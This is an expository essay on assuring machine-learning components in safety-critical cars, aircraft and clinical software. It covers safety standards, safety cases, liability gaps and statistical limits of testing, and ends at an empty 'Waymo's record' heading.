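# Assuring AI in Safety-Critical Systems: Control Theory, Liability Law and Social Philosophy

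## What is being assured, and three gaps in current assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include car brakes, aircraft flight controls and hospital infusion pumps. Assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that such a system is acceptably safe. Assuring conventional software is laborious, but the task is clear enough. Engineers write down what the software must do and then check that it does it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that medicine has so far kept its critical software, such as that in pacemakers, tightly defined so that its behaviour stays predictable.

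Machine learning upsets this arrangement. A learned component, such as the network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera image, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Engineers use learned components for tasks that nobody knows how to write adequate rules for, so nobody has a complete set of rules to check the finished component against. After a workshop of about 30 specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

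Better engineering evidence would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should be held responsible for the harm that remains. Ethics and law have long dealt with both questions, mostly on the assumption that a person was making the decisions.

### Reliability, robustness and safety

The basic terms come from the car industry's standards. Koopman and Widen (2024) collect and criticise these terms in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. In ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the definition of unreasonable risk includes an ethical term, because a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

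That definition of a hazard is too narrow for learned components because it covers only malfunctions, and a car can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous. A companion standard, ISO 21448, therefore covers any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, including behaviour that results from incomplete requirements or sensor limits.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. It is written R(t) = P(T > t | C), where T is the time of the first failure and C stands for the conditions. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up when inputs or conditions depart from those the designers planned or trained for, that is, when C no longer holds. Suppose a detector finds 999 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set of clear daylight pictures, but only 600 of 1,000 in fog. The first figure is still correct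 for clear daylight. Much smaller changes can matter too. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that scores an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and, in the next, as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign, although a human viewer could not tell the two frames apart.

Neither property amounts to safety. Habli et al. complain that engineers often discuss the safety of AI as if it were only robustness, without tracing how a technical weakness might harm a patient. The opposite mistake is to assume that a component which meets its specification makes the whole system safe. Koopman and Widen cite a driving system that worked as intended but was recalled for safety reasons, because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They also describe robotaxis in San Francisco that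 stopped when they met a situation they could not handle. Stopping is a sensible precaution for a car considered on its own, but some of the cars stopped in the way of emergency crews. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxi interference, though nobody has definitively shown that any of them led to an injury.

A safety claim also holds only within a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, patients) in which the system is designed to work. A pilot keeps an aircraft out of weather it cannot handle. Koopman and Widen stress that a driverless car must do this itself, by not setting out in fog if fog is outside its domain and by doing something acceptably safe if fog comes down during the journey.

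### A hidden pedestrian and a sepsis adviser

A driverless car is travelling along a residential street towards a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian, hidden from the car's sensors by the van, is about to step out. Once she appears, the car needs a distance d = vτ + v²/2b to stop, where v is its speed, τ the delay before the brakes take hold and b the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 8 metres at 17 mph and under 4 metres at 10 mph. If she steps out 6 metres ahead, a car doing 17 mph hits her even if its detector is flawless, so her safety depends on how fast the car approaches the van.

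Something very like this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo robotaxi was passing a queue of cars near a school at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl hurried out between two of them. The car braked, hit her and stopped almost at once. She had minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo puts the impact at under 6 mph and adds that, by its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison accounts for the car's fast braking but appears to take its approach speed as given. The approach speed is part of what the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wants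 to examine. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

The medical example is software that gives advice on treating sepsis but takes no physical action itself. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

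Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from hospitals in Boston. For each four-hour block the software uses 48 variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, and then recommends one of five dose bands for fluid and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. The training method is reinforcement learning: the algorithm receives a reward when a patient in the records survived for 90 days and a penalty when the patient died, and it looks for the policy, a rule that matches each state with an action, that yields the highest expected reward. The underlying model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state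 and the action:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

How the patient reached the present state therefore affects the advice only if one of the 48 variables records it. A doctor makes the final decision. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by the system's developers and safety engineers from York, describes the system as a proof of concept that was not fit for use as it stood. Their evidence came from old records, which they used to estimate what the advice would have achieved if doctors had followed it.

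### The three gaps

Burton and colleagues are an engineer at Bosch, two computer scientists, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, an unusual mix for an engineering paper. They distinguish three gaps. A semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and its specification. A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve moral blame. A liability gap occurs when the victim cannot obtain compensation for a harm, but could have claimed it if a human had acted similarly.

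They trace all three gaps to the same three causes. The first is an environment too complex and changeable to describe fully in advance. New kinds of vehicle appear on city streets, for example, and new bacteria and treatments appear in intensive-care wards. The second is the system itself, whose workings are opaque and whose information about its surroundings is incomplete. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to the system, which means that designers must now provide for situations that a driver or doctor used to settle by judgement. Farrell and colleagues use a partly similar classification, separating external problems, such as an unpredictable physical environment, from internal ones that follow from the developers' choice of AI. Systems that reason with explicit symbols are easier to verify, while machine learning handles large problems better.

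The street with the van shows the semantic gap. Everyone knows roughly that the car should go carefully there because someone might step out, but that does not settle how slowly it should go, past which vehicles, at what hours or how near to a school. The Santa Monica crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Under a specification that contained only the posted limits, 17 mph at that spot was correct behaviour. "Appropriate caution" requires more than obeying those limits, and nobody has written that requirement down as a number.

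Burton and colleagues argue that learning from examples only moves the difficulty of specifying careful driving. A network can learn to drive carefully without a definition, so engineers no longer have to write the specification. But they now have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, and the network's decisions are hard to interpret. Even when a rule is plain, it can be hard to ensure that a system follows it. Cars must not pass a school bus that is showing flashing red lights, yet in December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because its software could allow them to do so. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query into that recall because most of the violations came after Waymo said its fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The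 regulator has not yet established the cause, so the case cannot count as evidence against learned components in particular.

The AI Clinician is intended to treat and cure the patient, but its specification is to choose actions that lead towards states with a high score. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much. Festor and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by defining four kinds of hazardous decision and retraining the system with a penalty for each. By these definitions, the doctors in the records had made hazardous decisions at 2.2% of all decision points. The original AI Clinician recommended about 6% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made, and the retrained one 12% fewer.

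Those figures depend on how the hazards were defined. One of the four hazards was giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid, which doctors did in 53.7% of the low-pressure cases. Intensive-care doctors seem unlikely to make a serious mistake that often. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors were tolerating low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the study did not measure whether the "unsafe" decisions led to worse outcomes. A later simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, acknowledges the broader objection that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer to check a recommendation against.

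Suppose the car hits the pedestrian. If a person had been driving, people would ask whether he was going too fast or looking at his phone. Without a driver, the developers are the nearest candidates for blame, but they did not choose the car's speed on that street that morning and may have had no way to foresee it. Philosophers commonly require both control over an action and knowledge of its likely consequences before blaming someone, and the developers had little of either.

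The responsibility gap is narrower for the AI Clinician because a doctor makes the final decision, but it does not disappear. Habli and his co-authors argue that the doctor faces a dilemma. She can work out the treatment herself, in which case the software adds little, or she can accept advice whose origin she cannot inspect. Recent evidence on a different sepsis system suggests that doctors manage something in between. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared that system's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions to make. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best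 treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. The physicians therefore filtered out much of the bad advice but still often missed the best treatment, and the fact that a doctor has the final say does not establish how much of the blame for such a decision is hers.

The liability gap makes it harder for an injured person to get compensation. If a delivery driver carelessly injures the pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver and, through vicarious liability, usually the driver's employer. If software is driving instead, both claims disappear under ordinary English law as Burton and colleagues describe it, because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. The pedestrian can still sue the manufacturer, but she must prove a defect or a fault in a system that even experts struggle to explain. In the hospital, a patient can still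 sue a negligent doctor. But a doctor who reasonably relied on the AI Clinician was not negligent, even if a human colleague who gave the same advice as the system would have been.

### One problem or three

Burton and colleagues want engineers, ethicists and lawyers to work on the gaps together, partly because the gaps have common causes and partly because a measure in one field affects the others. The usual way to narrow the semantic gap is to restrict the system, for example to mapped districts or to motorways with no overtaking. Whether the lost benefit is worth it depends on how much risk society will tolerate. A human supervisor gives people someone to hold responsible but also introduces a new hazard, because busy people come to rely on the machine. The liability gap also affects engineering, because a firm that escapes liability when it replaces employees with software has a reason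 to do so even where the software is more dangerous. Burton and colleagues propose "tech neutrality", a law that neither rewards nor punishes the switch for its own sake. Designers also need advice before anything has gone wrong, for instance on whether a car may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle.

Problems with common causes may not need a common solution. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of an automated vehicle liable to the people it injures. This closes much of the liability gap for cars without improving anyone's specification or finding anyone to blame. Burton and colleagues call the Act an ad hoc solution because it doesn't cover other autonomous systems, but a legislature could pass similar acts for those. Their own proposals are also largely separate: restrictions on function for the semantic gap, a procedure from moral philosophy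 called reflective equilibrium for the responsibility gap, and a new statutory liability for the liability gap. They describe much of their programme for combining these as aspirational, and they offer no trial in which addressing the gaps together produced a safer system than addressing them separately.

The doubt seems right about remedies but is weaker about the facts they depend on. An insurer can pay the pedestrian without knowing whether 17 mph was too fast to pass the van. But the engineers who must set the speed for passing the next van need to know, and so does a court deciding whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

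## Safety standards and safety cases

Each industry has its own standards for assuring conventional software, but the steps are much the same. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes these steps for aircraft flight control.

### The conventional chain

The engineers begin by describing the system's surroundings. For an autopilot, these include the airframe, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with their known failure rates. They then write requirements for what the system must achieve there, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within a given range. Next, in hazard analysis, they look for circumstances in which the system could do harm, often by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. One hazard they would find is an autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command.

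For each hazard, engineers write safety requirements. Some of these set a tolerable failure rate. A failure that would prevent a safe landing must be so rare that nobody expects it in the whole life of all aircraft of that type, or about one failure per billion flying hours. Others constrain the design, for instance by requiring that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. The engineers must then check that a system meeting all these requirements would be safe. They often have to return to the hazard analysis, because a remedy can create new hazards. If they add a fire-suppression system, for example, they have to consider what happens when it fails.

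The engineers specify how the system will work only after this, and then write the code, tracing each part of it back to a requirement. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the verification that follows into three tasks. The engineers must show that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the code fulfils the specification, and that any code with no requirement behind it, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm. They do this mostly by reviewing the code, analysing it with automated tools and testing it. Finally, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

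According to Bloomfield and Rushby, faulty verification has not caused any accident to a modern aircraft. They trace the failures to earlier steps, above all the check on the safety requirements. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The engineers had not properly accounted for the possible failure of this sensor. Deciding what to require is therefore the hardest part of the work, even without machine learning.

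### Where learned components break the chain

Engineers can require a car's detector to report every pedestrian within 30 metres, but they cannot specify which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, lying in the road or carrying a mattress, while a life-size figure on an advertisement is not a pedestrian. Developers therefore supply thousands of labelled pictures instead of a specification, and nobody has a list of what the pictures leave out.

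Tracing the code does not help either. A layer of a typical neural network computes

y = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is a list of numbers from the previous layer, and W and b contain the numbers, called weights and biases, that training has adjusted. A programmer can write this in a few lines and trace them to a requirement to run the network. But the behaviour that makes the network a pedestrian detector comes from millions of weights, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. The engineers would have to show that almost the whole component, having no requirement behind it, does no harm.

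Test coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, loses most of its value for a similar reason. The strictest measure in common use in aviation, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own. The only decision in the layer above is whether a number exceeds zero. One photograph of an empty road produces thousands of numbers, some above zero and some below, so it could achieve full coverage of that code even if the detector missed every child.

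Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers can only test a machine-learned component from the outside, with random inputs, deliberate attacks and robustness checks, and that these methods give very low confidence. They would rather trust it less and surround it with simpler components that engineers can verify, such as monitors that check its outputs while it runs. They acknowledge that this is difficult in a car, because a monitor also has to perceive other road users and may need machine learning to do so.

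### Standards for road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, depending on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. Higher levels require stricter development work. This approach suits a brake controller better than a detector, which can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) adds that the standard was designed for deterministic software with operating limits that engineers could fix in advance.

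ISO 21448 fills part of the gap by sorting driving scenarios according to whether engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is a known scenario and, at 17 mph, can be an unsafe one. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are combinations of circumstances that expose a weakness, such as low sun behind someone in pale clothing. They then change the system or restrict its domain until it handles those conditions safely. They must also use simulations and randomised tests to search for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because nobody can count the scenarios that are still unknown. Developers must therefore argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires statistical evidence as well as a list of scenarios.

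ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to analyse how a triggering condition exposes a weakness in a learned component, how that weakness causes an error and how the error spreads through the system. They must also consider whether their data are complete and representative. Hodge and colleagues point out that the document sets out what developers must achieve but leaves them to find the methods.

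Finding the causes of a neural network's failures may be hard. In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA derived 19 criteria for evidence from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other publications, then compared six methods of explaining a network's behaviour against them. SHAP, the most widely used method in driving research, ranks the features of an input by how much each contributed to the output. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a chain of causes, which even a better ranking would not provide. The researchers also tested three of the methods on 1,996 driving clips that they had degraded with disturbances such as fog, darkness and motion blur. When the driving model failed without warning, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features only 52.9% of the time.

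The causal model that Priyadershi and colleagues prefer does produce chains. But it connected only three of the seven disturbances to the car's path, although a simpler comparison showed that all seven affected the path. Evidence in the right form can therefore still be wrong or incomplete. Priyadershi and colleagues also acknowledge that they read "causal" strictly and that a looser reading would favour their preferred methods less.

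UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, is built around the safety case. Its users must argue that an autonomous product is acceptably safe and must address long lists of topics, from sensors to maintenance, or justify leaving some out. It sets no pass mark for driving performance, so an assessor has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

AMLAS, a guidance document that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed help with the learned component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. For the pedestrian detector, a team would start from the hazard of hitting someone and derive a requirement, perhaps a maximum miss rate at a given distance. The team would then justify its choice of pictures and network, test the network on pictures kept back from training, and check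 that the detector still performs in the car. Each stage produces a piece of the safety case. AMLAS gives engineers an orderly way to replace the missing specification, but they still have to choose the miss rate and justify it.

### Aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more effort when a failure could do more harm. Its levels range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level C covers failures that would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Bloomfield and Rushby roughly associate levels C and D with failure rates of one in a million and one in a thousand, respectively. The limit for catastrophic failures is much stricter, at one in a billion.

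Machine learning has so far fitted into this system only at the lower levels. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) of the German Aerospace Center report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional processes up to level C, and only for selected applications such as recognising runway signs. They write that standard methods are insufficient for more critical functions.

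Regulators and industry are working on replacements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up through tests, and the W adds phases for training a model and checking what it has learned. Applicants would have to bound how far the model's performance might fall on new data and show that its behaviour is stable across the operational design domain. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing a standard for developing learned components, ED-324/ARP6983. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes it as still a draft.

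Christensen and colleagues study a case that allows much stronger evidence. A planned collision-avoidance system chooses its advice from a table that gives the best manoeuvre for each combination of positions and movements. The uncompressed table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but a current flight-management computer has about 512 megabytes. A neural network can hold a compressed version, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore run every entry through the network and store the errors in a small second table, which the system checks before it uses the network. The networks alone reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and adding the second table raised this to 100%.

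The guarantee covers the grid of situations in the table, and the researchers demonstrated it on simplified systems. The full versions have up to 10,000 times as many possible states. Still, nothing inherent in neural networks prevents exhaustive verification. It worked here because the original table was a complete specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, if necessary with backups or fail-safe plans, and must withstand attacks such as tampering with the training data. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs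 will distort its later training. The Article gives no figures, so providers still have to work out what "appropriate" means for each use.

The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include AI safety components in transport infrastructure and in products, for example in robot-assisted surgery. The Act's duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. An amending law came into force in July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

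In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies to makers of cars and aircraft only indirectly. The Commission must take the article's requirements into account when making rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. The 2024 text would probably apply Article 15 directly to medical software such as the AI Clinician.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Because the standards and the law give so few figures, much depends on the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

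A small example for the car on the residential street might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the mapped streets in daylight, the detector reports at least 99% of visible pedestrians between 8 and 30 metres ahead. |
| Argument | The detector exceeded 99% on the test pictures, and the test pictures resemble what the car will meet on these streets. |
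| Evidence | The detector found 9,960 of 10,000 pedestrians in pictures kept back from training. An audit compared the weather, time of day and types of street in the pictures with records from the mapped area. |
| Defeater | The detector may fail on pedestrians partly hidden by parked vehicles, and the test contains too few of them to affect the average. |

A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. Suppose a reviewer looks through the pictures and finds only 50 pedestrians partly hidden by parked vehicles, and the detector missed 30 of them. The detector's overall success rate is still 99.6%, but for this group it is 40%. Hodge and colleagues warn that averages over a fixed set of test data hide local failures like this. The audit missed the problem because it compared weather and streets but not how much of each person was visible.

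The developers could retrain the detector and test it on a few thousand pictures of partly hidden people. They could also exclude such pedestrians from the claim and make the car slow to 10 mph beside parked vehicles, which would give the detector more time to detect a person emerging. The safety case would then depend on the behaviour of the whole car, so they would also need evidence that the car slows down as intended. If they did neither, they would have to record the weakness as a remaining risk and persuade someone to accept it.

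A real safety case has many more branches. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) points to the SMIRK research project, whose members published a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. A safety case completed the year before had concluded that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems had produced it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence firm QinetiQ had served as independent adviser.

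Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss of the Nimrod, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but the people involved undermined it by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, returned to the Nimrod safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. About 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, were still open or had no proper remedy when it was handed over as complete. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. He found the same habits in military safety cases more generally. Consultants wrote them at great length to satisfy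 a rule, giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the procedure rather than the substance. He also called them self-fulfilling prophecies, because the consultants set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

The Nimrod had no learned component. The danger of fuel near a hot pipe is easy to understand, and the people who prepared the safety case had years to find it. A team preparing a safety case for a neural network has the same reasons to want a favourable answer and a much harder system to examine.

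Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe will collect different evidence from engineers who set out to show that it is dangerous, and will read the same results differently. She thought the second aim was much better for safety work. Sujan (2016) cites her paper for a further criticism, that there was little evidence that safety cases were an effective tool for regulators.

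Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own instead of commissioning them from industry, keep them short and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that they are for managing risk and should not assume safety. Britain's military kept the method. *MASSC*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, includes a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod disaster. The Nimrod safety case refutes the idea that a detailed document with an independent adviser is good evidence of safety, though one failure cannot establish that the method usually fails.

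### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, also worry about bias. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance itself. They address these hazards with a stricter method called Assurance 2.0.

An Assurance 2.0 argument may use only five kinds of step, such as breaking a claim into parts or calculating one value from others. Each step should be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. In the pedestrian example, the step from the test result to performance on the street works only if the pictures resemble the street. The safety case must state that condition as a claim and support it. Reviewers can attach a defeater to any part of the argument, and the case is not complete until each defeater is refuted or listed as a remaining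 risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

The method also includes measures of how much a piece of evidence E should count in favour of a claim C. One of them, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

P(E | C) is the probability of obtaining the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a good detector would pass a test on ordinary pictures 95% of the time, but a detector with a serious weakness would pass 60% of the time because most of the pictures are easy. The ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C) is then only about 1.6, and a reviewer who had thought the claim 50% likely to be true should raise that to about 61%. If the developers instead choose pictures on which a weak detector would pass only 5% of the time and a good one still 95%, the ratio is 19,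 and the same reviewer should move to 95%. Biased engineers tend to ask only whether the evidence fits their claim. To use the formula, they must also consider how well the evidence would fit if the claim were false, though they still have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

These rules directly address Leveson's criticism, but they depend on someone raising the right doubt. On the Nimrod, they would have made it difficult to sign off a safety case with 40% of its risks unresolved, but they would not have involved the maintenance crews in the review. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend independent and diverse reviewers for this reason. Their paper does not report any trial in which reviewers using Assurance 2.0 found more faults than reviewers using an ordinary safety case.

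Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that its reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their judgement. This is hard to achieve for learned components. Reviewers of a pedestrian detector, for example, can easily think of a type of clothing or a lighting condition that nobody has tested. If the standard were applied strictly, most claims that a learned detector is reliable enough on its own would fail it. This is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for surrounding such components with others that engineers can verify.

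### Safety cases for frontier AI

Under recent proposals, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models would also write safety cases. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, say that safety cases are becoming central to the governance of AI. They propose standard templates and a system in which developers write the cases, regulators or accredited assessors check them, and a registry stores the approved versions. A typical claim would be that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Such claims are hard to keep up to date because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the firms that use it.

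Bloomfield and Rushby criticised the companies' existing safety frameworks in 2024 for relying on weak outside tests and on adjustments to the model itself. They also see a problem that better testing would not solve, which is that the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know where customers will use it. Whoever builds the model into a particular product therefore has to do the hazard analysis and set the safety requirements. Aviation has most often gone wrong at these steps, even with decades of practice and a known aircraft.

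## What testing and operating records can show

Assessors who cannot trace how a learned component reaches its decisions can still run the whole system and count its failures. How much they learn depends on how rare the failures must be.

### How much failure-free driving is enough

Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile. Suppose that p stays constant and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

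e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in 20 would end without a failure. The probability that the system is safe may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test. One failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n.

The rule is easy to satisfy when the permitted failure rate is high. A farm vehicle that is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles needs to drive 3,000 miles without one. Road deaths are much rarer, and human drivers in the United States had 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. From that rate, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show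 that its rate was no higher. If deaths occur during the test, the fleet must drive much farther. By the researchers' method, a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was better, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still need 340 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument against relying on tests alone, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure of 115,000 years because they require only a billion failure-free hours. After that, the chance of another billion hours without a failure is only about even.

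These calculations also assume that the miles are a random sample of the conditions the system will meet in use, and that someone correctly judges whether each mile counts as a failure.

### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. But it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody knows all of those probabilities. When a test produces few or no failures, invented probabilities can largely determine the conclusion.

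Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target ε. The assessor also sets a floor that no vehicle could beat, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Many different lists of probabilities fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required level p is then at least

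θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the target ε and a bad one is only just worse than p, so failure-free miles provide the least possible evidence for distinguishing them.

Suppose the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. To reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the formula requires 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The method also requires far more miles once people have died. After 43 deaths, even the assessor who started at 90% would need about 79 billion miles to support the claim that the car's death rate is at least 20% below the human rate.

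The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. It could also come from the history of similar systems supported by similar evidence. Driverless cars have little such history, and a stopping system can help only when something has detected the danger.

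Bloomfield and Rushby use the same idea to justify a gradual introduction. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, they can expect about ten hours of failure-free use for every hour of failure-free testing. Ten thousand hours of failure-free tests could justify a first year in which a few vehicles run for a total of 100,000 hours, and a first year without failures could justify a larger deployment in the second. They acknowledge that early users bear more risk but consider this ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage. Koopman, they report, accepts the scheme only when the engineers have good grounds for their initial confidence, which a developer that begins with only test miles does not have.

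### Waymo's record

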